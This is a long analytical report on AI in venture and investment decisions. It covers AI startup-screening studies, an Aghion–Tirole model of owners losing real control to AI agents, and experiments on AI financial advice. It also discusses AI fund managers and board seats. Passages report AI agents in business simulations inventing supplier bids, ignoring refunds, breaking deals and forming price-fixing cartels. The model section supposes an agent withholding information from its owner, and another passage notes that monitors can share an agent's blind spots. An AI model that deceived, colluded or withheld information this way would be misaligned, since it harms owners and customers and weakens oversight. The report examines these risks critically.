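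Even a perfect forecast of which companies will succeed would leave out the price investors pay. Suppose startup A has a 20 percent chance of selling for $200 million and is otherwise worthless, and investors can buy shares at a valuation of $40 million. Startup B has a 5 percent chance of the same sale and a valuation of $5 million. If neither issues more shares, a dollar invested in A returns $1 on average and a dollar invested in B returns $2. A forecaster who ranked A above B would correctly identify the company more likely to succeed but choose the worse investment. VCBench records whether a company became large, but not what its early investors paid.

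### Tests with real investments

Tang, Carson and two co-authors came closer to measuring returns in an October 2026 report on DealsFlow, a screening system in use at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager. They ran it on companies that Sapphire had already backed and compared its scores with the value of each investment. Sapphire's records covered 243 investments, but the main results use only the 142 that were at least three years old, since young companies have had little time to fail.

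The language model, GPT-6 Luna, reads a company's pitch, searches the web and the company register, and rates the company on six factors, including its founders and market. Ordinary code then caps some ratings if the model has found no outside evidence for them. In a second call, the model looks for contradictions and can only lower the ratings. This restriction is a safeguard because language models tend to go along with a founder's optimistic account.

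The final scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with what the investments were worth relative to their cost. Without the cap and the second call, the correlation was 0.38. The system scored the survivor higher about 71 percent of the time when given one company that the fund later wrote off and one that it didn't. The size of the fund's first cheque, a rough measure of how confident its staff had been, had a correlation of only 0.03.

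That does not mean that the system beat Sapphire's staff. They had already approved all 142 investments, so the comparison leaves out their most important judgement, which companies to reject. Nobody knows how the rejected companies would have scored or what became of them. A cheque may also be small because a company needs little money.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. The system's web searches had no date limit, the company register showed each company's current status, and GPT-6 Luna's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes were known. Successful companies also leave more traces online than failed ones. The system found outside support for 64 percent of the factual categories for companies that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38 percent for write-offs. The difference could reflect real early progress or later publicity. A score based only on the amount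 of outside support had a correlation of 0.22, so the difference in support can't easily account for the whole result, but the model's other ratings drew on the same undated evidence. Tang and Carson accept that hindsight might explain part or even all of the correlation. Some of the paper's authors also work for Sapphire, which co-owns the software. Many of the values are the manager's own estimates for companies it hasn't yet sold.

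Bae and colleagues took more care with dates, using only information available at the time to assess 259 startups that five venture funds had considered in 2021. Their system had copies of a language model generate arguments for and against each investment, criticise them and keep the best ones. They counted a startup as successful if it had raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round, or a later round by September 2025. A quarter of the startups succeeded.

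One study concludes that its debate-based AI system matched the precision of human investors. But the funds used for comparison had backed only six of the 259 startups, two of which succeeded, and that sample is too small to measure anyone's skill. On the half of the data held back for the final test, the system's average precision across all possible cut-offs was 24 percent, while a random ordering would get about 25 percent. The debate format might still help investors think through a deal, but the test gives no sign that the system could tell good startups from bad ones.

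Newer models may do better than the ones in most of these studies, and the Kickstarter results suggest that the best models have some real predictive ability. But no study has yet recorded an AI's choices among live deals, at the prices on offer, alongside those of experienced investors, and then tracked the results for several years.

### Finding startups and saving time

Software has a clearer advantage in how much it can read. Tang and Carson timed two analysts on 20 new applications. Assessing one took 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 minutes with a DealsFlow report, including the time spent checking and correcting the report. Cited sources fully supported 84 percent of the reports' claims, though 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. At that speed, a fund could assess more than twice as many companies in the same time.

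Simple public data can also point to promising companies early. In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) counted how often the web addresses of 196 startups appeared in Google results before the Y Combinator application deadline. The 20 startups with the most mentions included 6 of the 11 that later had strong published sales or usage figures, while a random 20 would have included about one. The other five sold to businesses in narrow markets and had little public presence. The method used no language model, and the study measured progress after only a few months, so the result suggests only that these counts can help investors decide which startups to look at first.

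The search gets much harder when almost every candidate fails to raise money. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Only 528, or 0.78 percent, led to a Series A within 18 months. Three of Google's Gemini models ranked launches using anonymised numbers such as votes and comments. The best had an average precision of 3.4 percent, several times better than chance but below the 4.4 percent of a basic statistical model. The most capable of the three did worst. The data left out what the products were, which is the kind of information language models use best, so the result mainly shows that they are a poor substitute for ordinary statistics when the data are all numbers.

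### The case that people remain necessary

Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, has argued on a podcast that venture capital could be one of the last jobs people still do, because it is more art than science. His evidence, according to Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction*, is that even the best investors are usually wrong. This shows that the task is hard, but not that people have a special gift for it. With so many wrong picks, luck can be mistaken for taste. One of the three investors in the Kickstarter test did hardly better than chance.

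Andreessen's stronger argument is that investors have to judge how founders react under pressure and keep them from falling apart. He told the podcast that "you end up being a psychologist half the time", according to Fortune. No test has compared AI with an investor who has spent hours with a founder. The people in the Kickstarter test read only summaries, so they couldn't use this skill. The venture firms in the VCBench comparison normally do meet founders, and GPT-4o's corrected precision was still higher than theirs, but the model and the firms were choosing from different pools.

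*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case for human investors. Between May and December 2025, the Oxford team interviewed 30 people at firms that use AI heavily, and concluded that human conviction, gut feeling and networks will distinguish the best firms. The interviewees have an obvious interest in this conclusion, though they also know the tools better than most investors do.

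Hellmann and colleagues use "conviction" to mean a firm belief formed on little information, tested against the views of trusted experts, and backed by a willingness to take the blame. The experts may well give an investor information that no public source contains, which is an advantage over a model that has only public data. But a partner can share what the experts said with the model, and some firms already feed call transcripts and internal notes into their systems. Taking the blame matters to the people who supply the money, because they want someone to answer for a decision, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate.

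Gut feeling is harder to assess. The study argues that AI can't have it because it is a feeling and AI systems are not sentient. Yet several interviewees described gut feeling as pattern recognition that draws on experience and context, and software might learn to make the same predictions without feeling anything. So far, software hasn't predicted people's behaviour well. Firms that tried personality tests and scores based on founders' speech found them too noisy to use. Investors' instincts also have flaws, including well-documented biases about founders' gender and ethnicity, and a model trained on past investments may copy those biases.

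Horowitz accepts that AI might one day be better at picking startups, but he argues that "who gets to pick" matters just as much, since founders with several offers can choose their investor, and they care about relationships and reputation. The selection tests don't contradict this, because they all let the AI "invest" in any company it liked. An automated investor may need someone else to win over the founder and negotiate the price. One firm in the Oxford study invests whenever several AI models agree, with no conventional investment committee, but it never leads a deal and accepts only terms that it has set in advance.

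But access is a reason to keep people in the firm even if they no longer choose the startups. A well-liked partner could persuade founders whom an AI had selected to accept the firm's money. Andreessen argues that picking is only a small part of the job and that much of a firm's value lies in its relationships. If he is right, partners could also keep their jobs but lose their say over where the money goes as AI takes over selection. Supporting founders after the investment might remain a human job for longer too, although AI tools already suggest job candidates and possible customers.

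For now, nearly all the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied leave the final decision to people. Some had considered giving AI an advisory vote, but found it too agreeable or too unstable to count as an independent opinion. One exception has an investment committee of two partners and a model. The committee considers only deals the model has approved, though the partners can still turn those down. Partners elsewhere may have less freedom than their formal powers suggest, because software often determines which startups reach them. One firm estimated that only the top 5 to 7 percent of teams get a partner's direct attention.

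## Does the right to overrule an AI still give an owner control?

The right to overrule an AI, like a venture partner's right to turn down a deal, gives an owner control only when the owner knows enough to use it. An owner who loses control in this way and stops making most of the decisions can still end up richer, as long as the AI usually chooses what the owner would have chosen.

### How a better-informed agent gains control

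*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can keep the right to decide but lose effective control. In its model, an owner and an agent can carry out one of several projects, which all look the same until somebody investigates. The owner's best project earns a profit of B. The agent has its own favourite, perhaps because it is less work or helps the agent's career. An AI agent might have a favourite because its training gave it slightly different goals from the owner's, or because its supplier may profit from particular choices. Some projects are so bad that neither side would pick a project at random.

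1. The owner investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project would pay. A higher E costs more time and effort.
2. Meanwhile the agent investigates and learns the same with probability e.
3. If the agent is informed, it recommends its favourite.
4. An informed owner picks the best project, whatever the agent recommended. An uninformed owner approves the recommendation. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

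Congruence, written α, is the probability that the agent's favourite is also the owner's best project. In the simplest version of the model, the agent's favourite otherwise earns the owner nothing, so an uninformed owner loses nothing by approving it. The owner's expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers cases where the owner knows the best project and picks it. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed, so the owner approves the agent's favourite and earns B with probability α. The last term is the cost of the owner's research.

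Research is worth less to the owner when the agent is good. An uninformed owner already expects αeB, so becoming informed adds only (1 − αe)B. The owner does more research until the cost of learning slightly more reaches that amount. If B is 1 and the cost is E²/2, the owner chooses E = 1 − αe. (In the original model the last step to certainty is prohibitively expensive, but this simpler cost makes the arithmetic easier.)

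Suppose the agent is an AI system with a congruence of 0.9. If it is informed half the time, αe is 0.45, so the owner makes the decision 55 percent of the time. The owner's payoff is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 − 0.15, or about 0.60. If a better system is informed 95 percent of the time, αe rises to 0.855. The owner then makes the decision only 14.5 percent of the time, but the payoff rises to about 0.87.

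If the better system's true congruence is only 0.5 but the owner still believes it is 0.9, the owner does the same small amount of research and gets about 0.54.

| Agent | Decisions the owner makes | Owner's payoff | Part due to the right to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed 50% of the time, α = 0.9 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Informed 95% of the time, α = 0.9 | 14.5% | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Informed 95%, α = 0.5, owner believes 0.9 | 14.5% | 0.54 | 0.06 |
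| Informed 95%, α = 0.5, owner knows | 52.5% | 0.61 | 0.14 |

### When the right is worth having

The last column shows how much the owner would lose by giving up the right to overrule. Without that right, the agent's preferred option would go ahead whenever the agent was informed, and the owner would choose only when the agent knew nothing. The right is worth almost nothing when the agent is well informed and shares most of the owner's goals. It is worth the most to an owner who knows that the agent often prefers a different option, and less than half as much to an owner who trusts the same agent.

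Even the owner who trusts the wrong agent does slightly better than an owner with no agent, who would get 0.50. But this assumes that a bad recommendation earns nothing. If a bad recommendation lost as much as a good one gained, the owner who trusts the wrong agent would do somewhat more research but get only about 0.21.

The owner might discover the mistake by checking the agent's choices against their own research. Out of 100 decisions, the owner and the agent would both be informed on about 14. They would disagree once or twice if congruence were 0.9, and about seven times if it were 0.5. But if the fund made only 20 investments, the owner would have about a one in four chance of never seeing a disagreement, even with a congruence of 0.5. Real owners would find the mistake even harder to detect, because research on a startup seldom shows for certain which choice was best.

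The number of vetoes is a poor measure of control. The owner who gets 0.87 overrules the agent in only 1.4 percent of decisions because the two rarely disagree. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may not propose a project it expects the owner to reject, which also reduces the number of vetoes.

In their model, an agent might also prefer an uninformed owner. When the owner is uninformed, the agent gets its preferred option if the agent itself is informed, which has probability e. When the owner is informed, the agent gets that option only if the two agree, which has probability α. If α is 0.9, an agent informed half the time gains by helping the owner investigate, but an agent informed 95 percent of the time does not. An AI system would withhold information for this reason only if it were pursuing its own preferred option. In that case, the better informed it was, the more it would gain by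 withholding.

An uninformed owner can still use a veto to demand proof. If some projects would lose money and the agent can show which ones, the owner can refuse to approve any project until the agent shows that it isn't one of them. This works for evidence the owner can easily check, such as a bank balance or a signed contract, but not for a forecast of what a startup will be worth in eight years.

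### Why owners check less

Several things can give an agent more control even though the owner keeps the right to decide, and the first that Aghion and Tirole discuss is overload. If the owner in the example had ten such agents, and the owner's workload depended on the total amount of research, the owner would make only 1.45 percent of each agent's decisions. In the model, only the fixed cost of each subordinate limits how many the owner adds, and an extra AI agent may cost very little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or errors.

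Urgency has a similar effect, because research delays the project, which costs money. If rival funds use AI to make offers within hours, a partner who wants a week to think may lose the deal. An owner has more time to check a decision such as whether to sell a company, because a sale may take months to negotiate.

Owners also give an agent more control when they can measure its performance well, because they can reward results and have less need to examine each decision. At General Electric in the 1980s, head office mostly left the mature businesses to meet their budgets but was closely involved in the high-tech ones, where performance was harder to measure. Venture investments are more like the high-tech businesses because their results take years, so the owner of an AI-run fund has a reason to keep checking individual decisions.

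Having many owners usually weakens oversight too, as it did at the Pennsylvania Railroad. AI could help owners oversee decisions by making research cheaper. In the example, halving the cost of research would double the share of decisions the owner makes, from 14.5 to 29 percent.

Owners sometimes choose not to overrule a human manager, because managers work harder to find good projects when the owner is less likely to reject them. An owner can therefore gain from a reputation for intervening only in important matters. But intervention can also motivate people. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) gives the example of Apple's designers, who often said that Steve Jobs's interventions motivated them. He rejected many designs, but he knew the work well enough to keep their best features. Neither effect is likely to matter much for an AI system,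 whose effort depends mainly on its instructions and computing power. An owner therefore has less reason to give up the right to overrule an AI than a human manager.

### Letting the AI propose and a person approve

An owner doesn't have to choose between making a decision and handing all of it over. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

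- Initiation: someone proposes what to do.
- Ratification: someone approves or rejects the proposal.
- Implementation: someone carries it out.
- Monitoring: someone measures the results and rewards or penalises the people responsible.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They expect successful organisations to give decision control to someone else when the people who manage decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. They predicted that outside investors in a small venture-backed company would insist on this separation. The contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg later examined fit the prediction, since founders ran the companies while investors had board seats and vetoes.

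An AI-run fund could work the same way, with the AI proposing and carrying out investments and a person approving them and tracking the results. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has already tried something similar by putting an AI manager called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had needed a reminder of the relevant policy, which it had written itself.

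The right to approve an AI's decisions protects an owner much less when the approver depends on the AI for information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to AI: a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still have to sign off. Suppose an AI reads 2,000 pitches and shows a partner three. The partner can reject all three, but can't choose a better startup from the other 1,997 without redoing the AI's work.

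Fama and Jensen also point out that no single owner of a large organisation has the detailed knowledge to approve everything, so owners delegate approval and monitoring as well. An owner who can't keep up with an AI would probably delegate these steps to another AI. If the same model proposes and approves the investments, the approval isn't an independent check.

### How often people overrule AI advice

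Experiments on financial advice show that people with the final say sometimes overrule the AI, though not always to their benefit. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to assess ten personal loans each, then reassess them after seeing a machine-learning model's rating of the default risk. The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's in 70 percent of the 270 cases. Departing from the model in the other 30 percent did not make the advice significantly more or less accurate.

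The bank's customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, but found no evidence that they thought the advice was better. A person's involvement can therefore make others more willing to follow an AI's advice even when that person has not improved it.

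People who manage their own money tend to move partway towards an AI's recommendation. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees a hypothetical pension balance to divide among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. After making a first choice, each person saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise. About 81 percent did, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested change.

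The two recommended portfolios came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had the same product information. The researchers assigned the portfolios at random, so they could measure how much the advice mattered. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk, so an owner's risk could depend on which model gave the advice. The experiment ran in spring 2024, and participants could not question the AI about its advice.

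A chatbot that can argue for its recommendation has more influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given amount invested, one fund was certain to pay more. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted one fund, chosen at random. In another version, people knew that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

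| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Person with no financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64 percent of people chose the better fund. That share rose when the chatbots promoted the better fund and fell when they promoted the worse one. For the neutral chatbot, the share averaged about 61 percent across the two cases, so an adviser that favoured the better fund half the time left people no better off than no adviser. Telling people about the bank's interest did not protect them. The professional advisers were almost as persuasive as the chatbots, though only 200 investors took part in that comparison.

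Financial knowledge gave limited protection. One group of investors, who tended to know more about finance, chose the better fund 88 percent of the time without advice. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half of them chose the better one, even though they were free to ignore the chatbot. The fee comparison was hard, but it could be completed, whereas a venture investor would have much less chance of checking a persuasive case for a startup.

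Intervening more does not always help the investor. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites data from an AI-powered investment adviser whose users earned worse risk-adjusted returns when they intervened more. This is only a correlation, and anxious or inexperienced investors may both intervene more and choose worse, so the data don't show that any particular user would have done better by not intervening.

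### AI agents in charge of a business

Tests in which AI agents run a small business give some idea of how far the agents follow the owner's interests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average.

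Later models competed against each other and could exchange emails. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The model also invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored customers' refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors.

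Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also communicated much more with other agents, which may explain part of the difference.

Opus 5's congruence looks high if the owner cares only about the bank balance, but a real owner could also face fines for price-fixing, lawsuits over refunds and suppliers who refuse to deal with the company again. The simulation's score leaves these out, and an owner who judged the agent on profit alone would miss them too. The models may also behave differently in a real business, where other people would bear the consequences.

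Agents have done worse with real businesses, mostly because they were disorganised. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to open a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700 in about its first month. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because it forgot earlier orders.

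According to *World's first AI store manager*, Luna had a budget of $100,000 for the San Francisco shop, signed a lease and hired staff. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money in September 2026, although its employees were happy.

Outsiders can also manipulate an owner's AI agent, so the agent can harm the owner even if it has no goals of its own. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when an AI ran a small shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Founders have a much stronger incentive than those journalists to find out what persuades an AI investor.

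In the model, the café's forgotten orders are a case of low e, because the agent lacked knowledge it needed. The false bids and broken deals are a case of low α, at least for an owner who wants to stay within the law. Better AI models may fix low e sooner than low α.

### Can owners control an agent that knows more?

A pessimist would say that AI can only weaken owners' control. Shareholders already struggle to direct human managers, who work full time on one company and know its people and problems, while a diversified investor holds shares in hundreds. Outside investors can often do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers could know more, act faster and coordinate better with each other, and they might run businesses that no human investor understands. People could then remain the legal owners of companies long after losing any practical influence over them.

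This assumes the owner faces the AI without help, but owners could use other AI systems to check the agent's claims and look for signs of self-dealing. In the model, E rises when research takes less effort, so the owner regains some control without having to match the agent's knowledge alone. The benefit depends on whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad and a monitor normally catches 80 percent of the bad ones. Bad proposals that get through would then make up 2 percent of all proposals. If the monitor shared the agent's blind spot in half of the bad cases and missed all of those, the figure would be 6 percent.

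A monitor from another company should help, but it might not be enough, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text and can also cooperate. In the vending test, three companies' models tried to coordinate prices, but their agreements kept breaking down, and none of the models had the job of monitoring the others.

An owner can also choose the AI's goal and set limits on risk. Even without special knowledge of startups, an owner can forbid the AI from borrowing money or putting more than a tenth of the fund into one company, and ordinary software can enforce both rules. But the AI can still make bad choices within such limits, and strict ones could keep the fund out of the few companies that produce most of the gains.

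Goals are harder to get right, as the vending tests suggest. Human agents learn much of what an owner wants through conversation and shared experience. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people have to spell out the background reasons for what they want in advance, in a form that an AI can follow and people can later inspect. An owner who asks for the highest return may forget to rule out many things that a human partner would know not to do.

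An owner can replace an AI that performs badly. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement as "contingent delegation": the agent acts without prior approval, and the owner can step in later at a cost. The owner therefore tolerates any problem that costs less than stepping in. If switching to another AI costs a fund $5 million, it isn't worth switching to prevent a $3 million loss. Switching would be cheap if several systems were equally good and the fund kept its own records, but could be very expensive if only the current system understood the fund's hundred companies.

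The threat of replacement may also work differently on software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the remedies economists and courts developed for human agents are harder to apply to AI. Fear of dismissal can make managers behave well because they need a salary and a good reputation. The threat may have no such effect on an AI, although the company that sells the system would still want to keep the customer.

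Finally, an owner who thinks the results are too poor or the risks too high can withdraw the money without understanding individual decisions. This works well for shareholders in a large public company, who can sell in seconds, but badly for limited partners, who commit their money for ten years and can learn little from a fund's early results about how it will end up. A limited partner who becomes suspicious in year three can refuse to back the next fund, but the AI may already have chosen most of the current fund's companies.

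## Which investment decisions has AI already taken over, and which does the law reserve for people?

By late 2026, AI systems at a few hedge funds were choosing trades without a person approving each one. In venture capital, shareholder voting and boardrooms, people still had the final say in almost every documented case. The law explains only part of this difference. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but American law doesn't require a person to choose a venture fund's investments.

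### How far delegation has gone

An AI system can help with research, recommend a decision, make a decision that a person has to approve, or make one that needs no approval.

| Case | The AI's role | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel, a hedge fund manager | Research help, often to challenge people's ideas | The investment teams |
| Proxy IQ, JPMorgan's system for voting clients' shares | Recommendation | Portfolio managers |
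| A venture firm whose investment committee is two partners and a model | Decision with human approval | The partners |
| A venture firm that invests when several AI models agree | Decision without approval, on terms set in advance | The firm, by changing its rule |
| Bridgewater's AI fund | Decision without approval of each trade | Staff who control risk |
| Private investors' trading agents | Decision without approval | The account holder |
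| SKAI, on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign fund | One vote among eight | The Kazakh government |

### Hedge funds and private investors

Quantitative hedge funds have let computers trade without human approval for decades, but people usually designed the strategies. Bridgewater Associates, which manages about $102 billion, wanted machine learning to come up with the strategies too. It began testing the idea in late 2023 with about $100 million of its flagship fund's money (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). In July 2024 it started a separate fund with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients.

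Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, said that people would still help manage risk, acquire data and execute trades. According to The Wealth Advisor, the AI also executes trades, while people control risk and can use a manual "kill switch". In both accounts, the system decides what to buy, and the staff can limit or stop it.

The AI fund had grown to more than $4.5 billion by the autumn of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) reports that it gained 16.4 percent in the year to September 29, while Pure Alpha, the flagship, gained 18.4 percent in nine months. *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026) reports that both gained 8.1 percent in the first half of the year. The AI fund had averaged 13.2 percent a year since late 2023, a figure that seems to include the months when it was a $100 million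 trial.

Those are respectable returns, but they don't show that the system invests better than Bridgewater's people. The figures come from unnamed sources and cover less than three years. Jensen also helps run Pure Alpha, so the two funds may share ideas. The AI fund still holds only about 4 percent of the money Bridgewater manages.

A kill switch is more useful to a hedge fund, which can usually sell its holdings fairly quickly, than to a venture fund, where it only prevents further purchases.

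Other large managers have given AI a smaller role in investment decisions. Some teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. But according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but to form the investment case themselves. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the hedge fund manager Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff become too dependent on AI output. Managers who charge for human judgement have an interest in defending it, though they would also profit from any system that clearly did better.

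Smaller firms make bolder claims. On its Y Combinator page, *Standard Signal*, the company advertises itself as the first hedge fund to research and execute trades purely with AI. Y Combinator also lists it as founded in 2026 with a team of one, so the claim describes what the founder is building and is not evidence of how well it works.

Brian Kelly closed his hedge fund and built a new one around AI agents. One does research, another watches the market, and a third looks for flaws in every investment idea. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”基金，他用Agent重做一家“AI对冲基金”* reports that a team of seven or eight had cost millions of dollars a year, while the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000. The agents replaced his staff, but Kelly still runs the fund.

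Private investors can go further because they don't need anyone's permission. AI agents now manage real money, according to Small's *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who get AI to write trading programs and hand their share portfolios to agents. These investors can take back control at any time, but an agent could lose a lot of money before its owner checks on it.

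### Venture funds, real and advertised

Hellmann and colleagues found that venture firms have delegated much less, and even ai16z, the best-known apparent exception, may not have been run by an AI. It was a crypto project with a tradable token, and its name plays on a16z, Andreessen Horowitz's nickname. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports a class action that the law firm Burwick Law filed in New York in April 2026. The suit accused the project of falsely marketing itself as an autonomous venture fund managed by an AI, when insiders allegedly controlled it. The founder, Shaw Walters, dismissed the claim. The two sides settled before any court decided who had made the investments, and the project transferred its remaining money to a group of token holders.

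The tokens were once worth $2.5 billion in total and are now worth about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. That collapse isn't good evidence about AI's skill as an investor either, because a token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, which can have little to do with the investments behind it.

Regulators have punished other investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. Such claims can lead clients to think they are relying on AI when they are relying on human managers they never assessed. In March 2024 the SEC announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data, such as spending and social media activity, to improve its investment predictions, but it had not.

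### Shareholder votes

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using outside firms to advise on its shareholder votes at American companies and switched to Proxy IQ, an AI system it had built itself. Banking Dive reports that the change was due to finish by the end of March.

Reports differ on how much Proxy IQ decides. Fortune (2026) says JPMorgan relies solely on the system, and the law firm Paul Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would use AI tools to "make voting decisions". But Private Banker International, citing an internal memo seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Proxy IQ analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. The Daily Upside also says the managers use Proxy IQ's data to guide their votes. The accounts based on the memo are probably more reliable, and according to them people still decide how to vote.

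Paul Weiss puts the assets involved at about $4 trillion. Fortune puts them at more than $7 trillion, perhaps because its figure includes more of the bank's wealth-management clients.

AI has more clearly replaced the firms that advise asset managers on shareholder votes than the people who cast those votes. Cheffins found that big asset managers already bought recommendations from specialist firms and seldom departed from them. Spending five minutes on each vote would take 2,500 hours if there were 3,000 meetings with ten resolutions each, and most of that work would fall in the spring, when American companies tend to hold their meetings. JPMorgan has enough staff to review every vote this way but little reason to, since most resolutions are routine.

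Building the system in-house changes who can influence the advice. JPMorgan decides what Proxy IQ looks for, and the bank sells services to many of the companies whose directors it votes on. The outside firms also had conflicts of interest, but JPMorgan did not write their recommendations.

### An AI on the board

On September 26, 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund manages more than $88 billion, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *The second meeting of the Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

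In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. The system draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. A human director who depended that heavily on the fund would not normally count as independent.

Later documents describe a more modest role for SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

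SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Attendance doesn't show whether its vote ever affected a decision. On a board of eight, one vote can change the result only if the other seven split four to three, and then only by producing a tie. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would also write SKAI's prompts, and that outsiders would never know how. The government can remove any director, so it can end the experiment at any time.

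Other boards have given AI a seat without a vote. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, made a system called Aiden Insight a board observer. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture firm in Hong Kong, announced an algorithm called VITAL as a board member, but it too was only an observer.

### Must a director be human?

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. An AI therefore can't be a director, but it can advise a board or sit in on its meetings.

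Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies contains the same requirement, so SKAI's position is legally doubtful. In reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund cited a separate law that lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. But as Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, that law covers who chooses the directors, not who may serve as one.

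SKAI also needs someone to upload the documents, set up its participation in meetings and sign its ballots, yet Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions. The board made its decisions by absentee ballot at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to seek written assurances of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision that SKAI took part in.

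That risk may be small. According to Ospanov, only a shareholder or a director who was absent or voted against a board decision can challenge it in court. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from another director.

The rule that directors must be human matters less for venture funds. Most American venture funds are limited partnerships, and Delaware lets a company serve as the general partner. That company can be a limited liability company (LLC), which doesn't need a board. An AI can't be the general partner because it isn't a legal person, but the partnership agreement could require the general partner to invest in whatever an AI selects. The startups the fund invests in are usually corporations, so they would still need human directors.

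### What directors and advisers can't hand over

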